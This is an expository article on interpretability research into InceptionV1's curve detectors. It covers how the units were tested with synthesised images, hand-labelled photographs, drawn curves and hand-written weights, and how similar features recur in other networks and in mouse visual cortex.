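The team first synthesised images to excite the curve units, including sets of images optimised to differ from one another. Every image still showed curves. This is good evidence that nothing very different from a curve excites the units about as strongly, but weaker evidence about stimuli that excite them only slightly.

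Besides the curve itself, the images showed bright, opposite colours on either side of it and short lines at right angles to it, like the teeth of a comb. The team suggested several explanations for these lines, such as the spokes of wheels, the marks around a clock face or a side effect of how the network builds its detectors, but did not settle on one.

To study weaker responses, the team ran ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded unit 3b:379's total before the rectifier. This total averages about −200 and is positive in about 11% of cases, so the unit is inactive for most inputs. Among the positive values, frequency falls exponentially as activation rises, so very strong activations are extremely rare. The table shows what the team found in images sampled from different parts of the range.

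| Total before the rectifier | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the synthesised image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or at a slightly wrong angle |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images with no arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees from the preferred angle |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle |

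The response therefore weakens as curves match less closely. The last row would be invisible after the rectifier. Curves at the wrong angle inhibit the unit more than images with no curve do.

### Labelling without seeing the activations

Anyone who looks at images sorted by activation knows what they are supposed to find. Cammarata therefore labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The team divided the range into bins 100 wide and drew the same number of images from each. Cammarata used four labels:

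- A *curve* has an orientation similar to that of the curve in the synthesised image and crosses most of the image's width.
- An *imperfect curve* is similar but has at least one significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts the arc.
- An *opposing curve* is more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle.
- An *unrelated* image has no curve.

Activation separated the labels cleanly, but many images that activated the unit were labelled neither as curves nor as imperfect curves. To find out why, the team traced each response back to the previous layer, 3a. Each 3a unit contributes its activation times its weight to the total of 3b:379. This calculation treats two successive sets of weights as one and ignores a rectifier between them. The team then synthesised an image that excited the 3a units in proportion to the absolute values of their contributions, so that inhibiting features would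 also appear.

This method, called attribution, helped test whether 3b:379 was a clock detector. Many of the photographs that excite the unit most are of clocks, but attribution indicated that the curves in the images caused the response. It also revealed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. He had found these hard to judge, because after looking at hundreds of curves he began to see afterimages and could not tell subtle curves from illusions. The team suggested that the unit was better than a person at detecting such curves.

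This last step is partly circular. Unit 3b:379 gets its input mainly from 3a units that detect simpler curves and lines. If some of them responded by mistake to a patch of fur, the attribution image would still show a curve, because it displays what those units normally detect. The image can show which 3a units caused a response, but someone else would have to look at the photograph to confirm that it contains a curve. Only one person, who already knew the unit well, labelled the images, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

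### Curves that barely activate the unit

By drawing equally from every bin, the team included far more strong activations than ordinary photographs produce. To estimate how the labels are distributed over all of ImageNet, they combined the share of each label in a bin with how common that bin is:

P(label and bin) = P(bin) · P(label | bin)

Awkwardly, unit 3b:379 seemed to be only weakly active, or not active at all, for most of the images that count as curves. Strong activations are so rare that they did not show up on the graph.

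In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) raised the same problem for units said to detect objects. Of the 60 images that activated one AlexNet unit most strongly, 59 showed monarch butterflies. But the network had correctly classified 1,241 photographs of monarchs. The other 1,182 activated the unit less strongly, and 72 of those did not activate it at all. With a threshold low enough to include most of the monarchs, over 99% of the images above it showed something else. Gale and colleagues suggested that a unit might reasonably count as a detector if, at some threshold, it responds to most members of a category and most of what it responds to belongs to that category. Although they tested units for objects rather than curves, their standard applies equally well to unit 3b:379.

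Cammarata's team first replied that labelling errors probably explain part of the result. To see why this is plausible, suppose the unit is inactive for 89% of images and the labeller mistakenly sees a suitable curve in 3% of those, or about 2.7% of all images. If strong activations account for 0.1% of images and every one of them is a real curve, 96% of these supposed curves would come from images that leave the unit inactive, even though it had responded to every real curve. The team said they did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual graph of false alarms against misses, because of this sensitivity to errors. But it also prevents the labels from showing that the unit responds to most curves.

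Their second reply was that counting images is the wrong way to measure what a unit does. A large activation can affect later layers more than a small one, so they weighted each case by its activation. This gives its contribution to the expected value, or average activation:

E = Σ x · P(x)

Suppose that out of 1,000 images, 890 leave a unit inactive, 100 give it an activation of 10 and ten give it an activation of 200. Those last ten are 9% of the images that activate the unit, but they supply two-thirds of its total activation. For unit 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves supplied 55% of the total activation. The team considered this consistent with a real curve detector and attributed the rest to labelling errors or to noisy images that wrongly activate the unit.

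The 55% figure answers only part of the objection. Write a_i for the activation on image i, and let c_i be 1 if the image has one of the two curve labels and 0 otherwise. The figure is then

S = Σ a_i · c_i / Σ a_i

An image with an activation of zero adds nothing to either sum, so S would stay the same even if the unit failed to respond to a million curves. Extra labels can raise S but not lower it, and labeling every image a curve would raise it to 100%. S would therefore fail the extra labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues, who describe one common failure of explanations as including concepts that are present in images but do not activate the unit.

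The sampling of the 800 images has a similar effect. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the correlation between activations and labels is a reliable measure on randomly chosen inputs, but no longer reveals overly broad labels when half the inputs are chosen for their strong activations. Taking equal numbers of images from every bin also gives strong activations much more weight than they have in practice. The clean separation of the labels is therefore better evidence of what excites the unit than of how many curves it misses.

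The significance of the 55% figure also depends on how common the two kinds of curve are. If images containing them make up 5% of all images, they must activate the unit about 23 times as strongly, on average, as other images do, but if they make up 30%, the ratio is less than 3. Clear curves are rare in photographs, which suggests a ratio nearer the higher figure, but imperfect curves may be more common.

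So the measure supports the claim that most of the unit's output concerns curves, though the majority is modest. Finding out which curves the unit misses requires images whose curves are known without a labeller.

### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

To vary a curve's orientation, the team took photographs that strongly excited one of the ten units, rotated them step by step and recorded the activations of all ten. Each unit's response rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response faded, another's grew. Rotation leaves the content of a photograph unchanged, so this joint tuning test is good evidence that the units detect the same thing at different angles. If one unit had detected clocks and the next the backs of animals, their responses would not have followed one another like this.

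Photographs limit what an experimenter can vary, so the team wrote a program that draws curves of any orientation and radius. The idea came from similar experiments on curve-detecting cells in animals. Some of these drawings raised a unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. The drawings that activated a unit most had about the same orientation and curvature as the curve in the unit's synthesised image.

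These drawings are more direct evidence for causality than the synthesised images and attribution the team mainly relied on, because the experimenters chose everything in each picture and included no clock, wheel or animal that could have caused the response instead. The drawings also test generality. The units still responded when the team changed the colours or filled in the shape, and they tolerated a wide range of radii. Straight edges within a narrow range of angles partly activated the units, as one might expect, since a curve approaches a straight line as its radius grows.

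When the team plotted a unit's response against orientation and curvature, the active area was roughly triangular, because tighter curves excited the unit over a wider range of orientations. A tighter curve contains more orientations, up to all of them in a full circle, so some part of it is more likely to match the orientation that most excites the unit. For example, an arc 60 pixels long turns through about 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, but only about 14 degrees if its radius is 240.

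The triangles also had thin, wispy streaks, where a barely visible change in the curve moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile and reported the same weakness in many other families of units, starting with the edge detectors of the second layer. They had varied only two properties, and they expected worse weaknesses if every pixel could change. So although the units respond to a broad range of curves, a person might be unable to tell a curve that strongly excites a unit from one that excites it much less. The fragility may also account for some of the labelled curves that barely activated unit 3b:379.

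### Angles as a control

The units partly respond to straight edges, so they might respond to any shape with parts at the right orientation. To test this, the team replaced the curves with angles, each formed by two straight lines, and varied them in the same way.

The response map now showed two separate lines of activation. Along each line, one of the angle's two arms aligned with the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the lines met, at the angle that most resembled the whole curve. The team then drew a series of shapes that changed gradually from a sharp angle into a smooth arc. The strongest response increased at every step, and the space between the lines filled in until it formed the triangle seen for curves.

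If only the orientation of the parts mattered, rounding the corner should have made little difference, so the test rules out this simplest alternative explanation. The team acknowledged that they could not draw every possible shape, and Olah and colleagues had conceded that a rare second function could still escape all of these tests. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) provided further evidence on whether the detectors respond only to curves by using the weights to work out how the network builds them.

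### How complete the family is

The ten units do not fully cover every orientation. When the team plotted the units' responses around a circle, two large gaps appeared at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. This is partly because layer 3b also contains units that respond to curves at two different orientations, which help fill the gaps. Gorton later found directions in the layer that detect curves at some of the missing angles.

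The evidence is also uneven within the family. The joint tuning test covered all ten units, but the hand labelling covered only one, 3b:379. The team expected to understand the family in a week but spent months on it. They argued that a unit's basic function is usually clear at a glance from synthesised images and photographs, and that the later experiments confirmed their first impression of the curve units. But we can't tell from one confirmed impression how often such impressions are right, and the first five layers of InceptionV1 alone have 1,056 units.

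Unit 4a:406 in the next layer illustrates the risk. It seemed to detect upward curves but also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team concluded that it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. Someone who had tested it only with drawn curves might have called it an impure curve detector.

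The team also found curve units in the two layers it examined before 3b. Many of these earlier units have a weak second response to curves turned by about 180 degrees, which the team called an echo, but the units in 3b do not. The team did not explain this difference, but a recent study connects it to how the network represents orientation.

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs, Cammarata and colleagues (2026) argue that the curve units are partial views of a single feature. They describe InceptionV1's activations as a sum of a few blocks, each made of several directions, instead of a sum of single directions. One block was active for drawn curves at every orientation. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's activations traced a closed loop.

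The loop combines simpler cycles. Those that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn of the curve account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation in the block. The second cycle has the same value for a curve and the same curve turned by 180 degrees, so a unit that uses it will respond to both. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why the responses of some earlier curve units repeat every 180 degrees.

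Adding the cycles can also produce a narrow response like that of the units in 3b. Take the simplest case, where all three have equal weight and θ is the angle between a curve and the unit's preferred orientation:

f(θ) = cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ

This sum is 3 at the preferred orientation, 0 at 45 degrees, and −1 at both 90 and 180 degrees. A unit that computed it and then applied a rectifier would respond almost only to curves within 45 degrees of its preferred orientation. The bell-shaped tuning curves reported in 2020 are therefore compatible with either ten separate detectors or ten readings of one continuous loop.

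The 2026 result doesn't change the measurements of individual units, but it complicates the first of the three claims. If each feature is a single direction, layer 3b has a separate feature for each orientation its units prefer, and the gaps between those orientations are missing features. The layer could instead represent curve orientation as one feature that occupies several directions, much as word vectors represent the months of the year as points on a circle.

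## The circuit that builds the curve detectors

Tests with images show what activates a curve detector, and its incoming weights show how the network produces that response. To understand those weights, a researcher first has to interpret the hidden units they come from, whereas the inputs to Hinton's family-tree network were named people. The team at OpenAI worked back in this way from the curve detectors in layer 3b to the pixels, then checked its explanation by writing the weights of a similar network by hand.

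### Reading a grid of weights

A convolutional unit receives activations from several positions in the layer below, so the weights between two convolutional layers form an array indexed by horizontal position, vertical position, input channel and output channel. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) pick one input channel and one output channel, which leaves a small grid of weights. A positive weight in the top left corner means that the earlier unit excites the later one from above and to the left, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the later one from there.

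For the curve detectors in layer 3b, the grid is five by five. Layer 3a has 256 channels, so a single curve unit has 256 such grids, or 6,400 weights. Voss and colleagues start with the channels that have the largest weights and label each one with its feature visualisation, much as someone reverse-engineering a program names its variables. An error in a label would carry over into the interpretation of the weights.

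These grids are not stored in the network in this form. In the part of InceptionV1 that contains the curve detectors, one set of weights first compresses the channels of 3a into a smaller number, and a second set spreads over the five by five positions. The compressed channels often mix several unrelated things, so the researchers skip them by multiplying the two sets of weights. If u_ik is the weight from channel i of layer 3a to compressed channel k, and v_k(p) is the weight from k to the curve unit at position p, the combined weight is

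W_i(p) = Σ_k v_k(p) · u_ik

Voss and colleagues call the results expanded weights. The formula leaves out a rectifier that acts on the compressed channels.

### From edges to arcs

The network builds its curves over five layers:

1. Most units in the first layer are Gabor filters for edges or detectors of colour contrast.
2. The second layer combines Gabor filters of similar orientation into edge detectors that depend less on the exact position of the edge and on which side is darker.
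3. The third layer joins edges into short lines and tiny curves. About a quarter of its units are line detectors.
4. Layer 3a has larger but still simple curve detectors, along with more line detectors.
5. Layer 3b combines these lines and early curves into the full curve detectors.

The second step works because Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights. Suppose an edge with its dark side on the left gives one filter a total of 5 and its partner −5. After the rectifier, their activations are 5 and 0. If the dark side is on the right, they are 0 and 5. A unit that adds the two gets 5 either way, so it detects the edge regardless of which side is dark.

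*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of curve unit in the third layer. One responds most strongly to nested curves with the same orientation and increasing radii, and the team believes it helps later units respond to curves with a wide range of radii. The other responds to a line with shorter lines sticking out at right angles, like a comb.

The last step, from 3a to 3b, has the clearest pattern. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show the grid of weights that connects an early curve detector to a full one with the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. The full detector therefore becomes more active when short pieces of curve lie along the arc and tangent to it. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. When the early detector's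 orientation is close but not identical to the full detector's, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the arc where the two orientations agree better.

### A worked example

A three by three grid is enough to show how this works. Suppose a late unit detects an arc shaped like an opening bracket, "(". It receives input from two early units. A responds to short curves that bulge to the left, and B to short curves that bulge to the right. These weights are invented, but they follow the pattern in InceptionV1:

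| Row of the grid | Weights from A (same orientation) | Weights from B (opposite orientation) |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 2, 0 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Middle | 2, −1, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 2, 0 | 0, −1, 0 |

Suppose an early unit has an activation of 1 wherever its own kind of curve appears and 0.5 on a straight line, which is halfway between the two kinds of curve. The late unit multiplies each activation by the weight at that position and adds up the results.

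| Drawing | Active early units | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching arc, ( | A at top centre, middle left and bottom centre | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |
| Mirrored arc, ) | B at top centre, middle right and bottom centre | −1 + 0 − 1 | −2 |
| Vertical line | A and B, both at 0.5, down the centre column | 0.5 · (2 − 1 + 2) + 0.5 · (−1 + 0 − 1) | 0.5 |

The rectifier turns these totals into activations of 6, 0 and 0.5. The totals are in the same order as those the team measured for unit 3b:379.

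The negative weights may also explain why the curve units in 3b lack the echoes found in 3a, where units respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. Suppose A activates at 0.2 on right-bulging curves. The mirrored arc then adds 0.2 · (2 + 0 + 2) = 0.8 to the late unit's total. This would give the late unit an echo, but B lowers the total to 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, which the rectifier sets to zero.

The same pattern explains why curve detectors respond partially to angles. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022), a study of how to extract circuits automatically, points out that a corner is tangent to the corresponding arc at the arc's two ends. A corner therefore matches the positive weights there but not in between. Rounding the corner makes more of it match the weights, which is consistent with the OpenAI team's finding that activation rose steadily as it turned angles into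 curves.

The weights also offer one explanation for combing, the short lines at right angles to the curve in the synthesised images. A curve detector has to distinguish a single curve from a texture of many parallel lines, so parallel lines beside the curve should reduce its activation. Edge detectors in the second layer are inhibited by lines that cross them at right angles. A later unit that gets a little excitation from crosswise edge detectors beside the curve therefore loses that excitation when parallel lines appear there. Its activation can fall only by the amount those detectors were adding. *Curve Detectors* tentatively suggests that combing is a side effect of this excitation.

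### The same weights, rotated

So far this explains one curve detector. The other nine have roughly the same weights, turned to a different angle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance, after a term in mathematics. A function f is equivariant if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is an image patch and f(x) is the list of ten curve activations. On the left, g rotates the patch. On the right, g moves each activation to the unit for the new orientation. So rotating the patch and then computing the activations gives the same result as computing them first and then reordering the list. The curve detectors satisfy this only approximately, because their orientations are not evenly spaced.

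For this to happen, the weights need a symmetry of their own. If a is an early unit, b is a late unit and T turns both to a new orientation, then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

with the grid itself turned by the same angle. A quarter turn clockwise changes the bracket in the example into an arch. The positive weights move from top centre, middle left and bottom centre to middle right, top centre and middle left, and they now connect to an early detector for curves that bulge upwards.

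This symmetry greatly reduces the work of understanding a circuit. Ten early curve units and ten late ones are connected by 100 grids. If the symmetry were exact and the orientations evenly spaced, only the angle between the two units would matter, so someone could study just ten grids and get the rest by rotating them.

Olah and colleagues illustrated the pattern with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart. The early detector with the same orientation excites each one, the early detector with the opposite orientation inhibits it, and the grids of weights rotate from one unit to the next. The researchers chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, so the example is tidier than the family as a whole. They also warned that one member of a family may have slightly different connections or a small exception, which someone studying only the shared template would miss.

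Rotated copies of a detector can also feed a unit that does not depend on orientation. A circle looks the same at every rotation, and the network builds circle detectors by arranging curve detectors of every orientation around a centre. Small curve detectors in an early layer form a small circle detector, and larger ones in a later layer form a larger circle detector. Other feature families in InceptionV1 vary by colour, size or left-right reflection. Rotated families are common in the early layers, and mirrored pairs become more common in the middle layers.

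To test their understanding, Olah and colleagues trained a new network on ImageNet and required half of its units to come in 16 rotated copies. If they had correctly identified the rotated families of InceptionV1, similar ones should appear in the new network. It developed families of detectors for curves, for the boundaries of objects and for fur that parts in a particular direction. The design guaranteed rotated copies of whatever features those units learned, so the support for the prediction comes from their learning familiar features such as curves and fur partings. The new network classified images very badly, which the researchers attributed to not having tuned it.

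### A curve detector written by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues built an artificial version of the whole circuit. They used what software engineers call a clean-room approach, which means writing a program from an understanding of how the original works, without copying its code. One of them set the weights without training the network or looking at the weights in InceptionV1. Olah writes in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that a short Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. The artificial network has about 50,000 weights and other adjustable numbers.

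A program of this kind can be short because the symmetry lets it apply the same rule at each angle. The rule specifies where a tangent edge, line or curve should excite the next unit and where an opposing one should inhibit it.

Cammarata and colleagues compared the artificial and natural units on drawn curves, varying radius and orientation together. The artificial units' responses approximated those of the natural units across the range of curves. The main difference is that the artificial units do not cope with changes in colour and texture as the natural ones do.

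This result shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves. A picture that excites a unit can't establish this, because it doesn't show how the unit computes its response. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called writing weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems".

Many different sets of weights could detect curves, however, so a similar output does not prove that two networks work the same way. The case for the theory depends on two findings together: InceptionV1's largest weights have the pattern the theory describes, and a network with only that pattern behaves much like the original on simple drawings.

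Matching the natural units' responses to drawings is also easier than replacing those units in InceptionV1, where later layers receive the curve units' activations on photographs full of colour and texture. A harder test is to put the artificial units into the network in place of the natural ones and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the curve units altogether. A much smaller loss from the replacement would show that the artificial units reproduce what the later layers need. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open research problems, still includes the questions of how well anyone can hand-code curve detectors and whether the code can account for colour.

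### Predictions that editing can disprove

An explanation read from the weights predicts how a unit will respond to untested inputs and to changes in the weights. In the bracket example, deleting the negative weights from B should leave the unit with a response of 0.8 to the mirrored arc. If the edited unit showed no such response, the explanation of the missing echo would be wrong. A correlation between activations and labelled curves doesn't predict the effect of such an edit, because the correlation would be the same whatever mechanism produced it.

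Olah and colleagues argue in *Zoom In* that statements about a small enough circuit become a matter of mathematical reasoning. They accept that these statements are narrow, since a statement about ten units is little help in predicting what the whole network will do with a photograph.

The main example from deeper in InceptionV1 is a circuit for dogs' heads. ImageNet has around a hundred breeds of dog, and many of the network's units help to recognise them. Over three layers, the circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right, and each inhibits the other. Both pathways excite units in a fourth layer, so those units respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

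The inhibition makes the combination more selective than a simple sum. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. If each pathway fully subtracts the other's evidence, the final unit receives

max(0, L − R) + max(0, R − L)

This is 1 when one of L and R is 1 and the other is 0, and it is 0 when both are 1. The real inhibition may be less complete, and Olah and colleagues say only that the circuit has some properties of this "one or the other, not both" rule.

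The weights count against a cruder explanation, that the network responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. A unit that did this would also recognise heads facing either way, and the photographs that activate it most strongly might look the same. But units for a head with a neck receive excitation from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the excitatory regions for the two directions extend to opposite sides of the centre, which lets the snouts meet at the same point. Eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head detectors by more direct routes, so the two pathways are not the whole mechanism.

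When Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In*, they still planned to test this account fully by editing weights. In his talk, Olah reports one such edit, in which removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. Removing any useful unit might cause some mistakes, but the theory predicts that these should fall mainly on right-facing animals. Equally frequent mistakes on left-facing animals would count against it.

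This is good evidence that the network uses the unit, but the dog-head circuit is less well established than the curve circuit. It spans more layers, a dog's head is harder to draw than an arc, and the hand-written network only covered features up to curves. Olah and colleagues point out that the weights are just as easy to read in later layers, but artificial test images take much more effort to make. For a dog's head, they suggest generating the images from a three-dimensional model.

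### Small weights and the missing rectifier

The description of the curve circuit covers the largest weights and leaves out the long tail of small, unexplained ones. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in the weights to suggest a second cause of activation. But small weights can add up. If a hundred inputs with a weight of 0.05 are all active together, they contribute as much as one input with a weight of 5.

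Voss and colleagues say that they do not know how much the small weights contribute, and that the contribution could be important. Some of these weights may account for the natural units' tolerance of colour and texture, which the hand-written units lack. Cammarata's work on the circuit included tracing how shape detectors in successive layers receive increasing input from units for texture and other surface properties.

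A second weakness is that the method multiplies two sets of weights as if there were no rectifier between them, which can hide a strong connection completely. Voss and colleagues give the example of unit 3b:345, which detects object boundaries. One clue to a boundary is fine detail on one side and a smooth, often blurred, surface on the other. The unit receives input from earlier detectors for both arrangements, detail on the left and detail on the right.

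In a simplified version, let d₁ be the amount of fine detail on the left and d₂ the amount on the right. One earlier unit computes max(0, d₁ − d₂), the other computes max(0, d₂ − d₁), and the boundary unit adds them. If one ignores the rectifiers, the sum is

(d₁ − d₂) + (d₂ − d₁) = 0

so fine detail seems to have no effect. With the rectifiers, 3 on the left and 1 on the right gives a total of 2, and so does the reverse. The expanded weights are zero although the boundary unit depends strongly on detail.

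The analysis of the curve circuit skips one rectifier when it connects 3a to 3b. Its grids show a clear arc of positive weights, so the main connections have not cancelled out in this way, but weaker ones could have. Voss and colleagues suggest checking such cases by calculating how one unit affects another for a particular image, accounting for which rectifiers are open. The hand-written network is also a partial check because its output comes from running an actual network rather than from reading a simplified table of weights.

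### The labour involved

The ten curve units took months to study, and InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 units. In his talk, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 of them "quite well", covering around 80% of the early layers. That is the researchers' own judgement, and most of those units were studied far less closely than the curve detectors. Distill, the online journal that published the series, described its contents as early-stage exploratory research.

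This method is also easiest to apply in early layers, partly because one explanation can cover many units that detect rotated versions of the same feature. A unit near the output may take more work to explain, since a property such as a dog's breed has no simple geometry.

Automatic methods can do part of the search. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* removes weights while trying to preserve a chosen unit's activations on a chosen set of images, leaving the part of the network those activations depend on. For one circle detector, arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, while arcs at the same rotation but of different sizes depended on the same set. This would be expected if the detector combines curve units that each respond most to one orientation, across many radii, as the OpenAI team had concluded by hand for InceptionV1. The method finds which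 weights matter for a set of images, but a person still has to choose the images and work out what the remaining weights compute.

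## The search for the same features in other networks and in brains

Ten curve detectors took months to study, and that work is more useful if the same units appear in other networks. Recurrence is also evidence that a feature is real. A unit in a single network may be an accident of its random starting weights, but the same accident is unlikely to happen in several networks trained separately. A unit's label may also depend partly on who looked at the images used to interpret it. A program that matches units by their activations alone avoids this source of error because it uses no labels.

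This recurrence is the universality that Olah and colleagues proposed, and earlier researchers called it convergent learning.

### Matching units between networks

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of AlexNet's design on ImageNet from different random starting weights. All four had nearly the same accuracy, from 58.65% to 58.84%. The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so a detector that is unit 12 in one network might be unit 80 in another. To find such pairs, the researchers ran the ImageNet validation photographs through two networks and compared every unit in a layer of one with every unit in the same layer of the other. For units with activations x and y, the correlation is

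r = average of (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / (σ_x · σ_y)

where σ is the standard deviation. Each unit's match is the unit in the other network with the highest r.

| Convolutional layer | Number of units | Share with a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% |
| 2 | 256 | 63% |
| 3 | 384 | 37% |
| 4 | 384 | 8% |
| 5 | 256 | 25% |

That is about a third of the units across all five layers. The cut-off is also lenient, because at a correlation of 0.5 one unit's activation accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's.

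The best matches, with correlations near 1, still count against the idea that single units are no more special than random directions. Suppose the second network held the same information as the first, but each of its 96 first-layer units was an even mixture of all 96 in the first network. If the first network's units were uncorrelated and varied equally, the correlation between any unit in one network and any unit in the other would be only 1/√96, or about 0.10. Separate training runs would not have to produce the same units, yet for many first-layer features they did.

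A unit with no single match in another network may still correspond to several units there. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that covers the variety of human faces with six units and another that does so with five, so that one-to-one matching leaves a face unit unmatched. They therefore predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network and penalised large weights, so that only a few stayed above zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough for fairly accurate predictions in the first layer, and 2.5 in the second. In layers 3 to 5 the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers did not understand why.

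Later work supports the basic result. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that hard tasks force networks towards similar solutions. It reviews large comparisons of image networks and reports unit-by-unit matching scores well above chance.

Correlation doesn't show what the matched units detect. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated even though they are importantly different features. They wanted researchers to characterise a feature first, then show that it forms in many networks, and then that the same weights compute it.

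### Detectors for a change in texture

The best attempt to meet that standard concerns a kind of unit the researchers had not expected to find. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues (2021) described 15 units in layer 3a of InceptionV1 that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Fine texture has a high spatial frequency, meaning light and dark alternate over short distances.

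The photographs that activate these units most strongly often show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others show brushed metal next to a shiny screen, or the text of a watermark, so the units can also respond where there is no boundary between objects. Schubert and colleagues also drew artificial patterns with different frequencies on each side and rotated them. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the 15 units covered the full circle, as the curve detectors roughly do.

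A network could build a high-low frequency detector by combining smaller units that already detect a change in texture in a particular direction, or by arranging general detectors of fine and smooth texture side by side. The weights show mainly the side-by-side arrangement. The strongest inputs from the layer below fall into two groups, and the same two groups feed all the high-low frequency detectors.

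To isolate the groups, the researchers applied a form of matrix factorisation to the weights. For one detector, the weight from channel c at position p is approximately

W_c(p) ≈ h_c · H(p) + l_c · L(p)

The nonnegative numbers h_c and l_c give the channel's share in each group. H(p) and L(p) are the groups' weights at each position and can be positive or negative. Tests with artificial images of a single frequency confirmed that one group responds to fine texture and the other to smooth texture, mostly regardless of orientation.

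H and L turned out to be near mirror images. In a simplified detector, H is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and L is the reverse. If a photograph has fine texture of strength 3 on the left and smooth texture of strength 2 on the right, the total is 3 + 2 = 5. Swapping the sides gives −5, which the rectifier turns into zero. Fine texture of strength 3 on both sides gives 3 − 3 = 0, so the unit doesn't respond to texture that is the same on both sides.

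In the next layer, these detectors mostly help to find object boundaries. Of the 20 units in 3b with the largest weights from them, eight take part in some kind of boundary detection. Most of these later units ignore which side has the fine texture, as does unit 3b:345, whose weights Voss and colleagues examined. They combine the detectors' output with edges and colour contrasts. A change in texture where an object should be continuous can also inhibit, through negative weights, a unit that detects the object.

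### The same circuit in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, a network whose layers add their results to a running total. Olah and colleagues had also shown examples from VGG19, along with curve detectors in the same networks. In InceptionV1 and Schubert and colleagues' three networks, the units all lie between 29% and 33% of the way through, measured by dividing the layer's number by the total number of layers. Each network has a family of these units covering the full circle of orientations.

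The weights also have a similar structure in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50. Factorising them again gave one group for fine texture and one for smooth texture, with nearly opposite weights. The groups also appeared in networks without the narrow layer that InceptionV1 has before 3a, so that layer's compression of the channels isn't needed to explain them.

This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between pictures because it covers both what the units detect and how the networks compute it. But it comes from a handful of convolutional networks, most of them trained on ImageNet, and the researchers chose the matching units by eye. An AlexNet trained on Places had some candidate units for three directions of change. In 2020, Olah and colleagues left open whether features generally recur across networks or whether only a few low-level ones do.

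### Cells in the mouse visual cortex

Olah and colleagues suggested a harder test. If researchers found a feature in a network that biologists did not know about, and biologists later found it in an animal, that would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Curve detectors would not work for this test, because biologists already knew of cells that respond to curves. Some neuroscientists had told Olah's team that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

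Six years later, a study of mice found something similar without setting out to look for it. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, wanted to know how much an image can change without reducing a cell's response. They worked in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and proceeded as follows:

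1. Show an awake mouse 5,100 photographs from ImageNet while a microscope records the activity of thousands of cells.
2. Train convolutional networks overnight to predict each cell's response to any image.
3. Use the trained networks to synthesise the image that should excite a cell most, then 20 images that differ from one another as much as possible but should each produce at least 85% of that response.
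4. Show these images to the same mouse the next day and record the same cells.

The third step resembles the varied feature visualisations of 2017, but here the researchers could also test the images on the real cell. Across 500 cells, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, compared with a predicted 85%.

For many cells, the varied images divided into two areas. One area always contained the same pattern, and the other could contain any piece of a certain texture. Images built this way excited the cells 86% as strongly as the original varied images, while images with a texture across both areas excited them only 31% as strongly. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly selected cells, the area with the changeable texture had the higher spatial frequency. Simulations of the simpler cell types Hubel and Wiesel described showed no comparable preference.

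The two areas also tended to line up with the outlines of birds in photographs. When Ding and colleagues replaced the birds and backgrounds with stripes, their model predicted that 99.1% of the cells would respond most to an image with a boundary. The preferred boundary was a difference in frequency alone for 39.2% of the cells, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

Ding and colleagues wrote that the result "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. Both the mouse cells and the detectors in InceptionV1 respond to a contrast in frequency, which is probably useful for finding boundaries. They are less alike on the smooth side, where the InceptionV1 detectors seem to respond to smooth texture in general, while the mouse cells prefer one particular pattern and respond less when it shifts. InceptionV1 has 15 such detectors among the 256 units of layer 3a, but the preference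 in mice is a tendency across most of the cells sampled.

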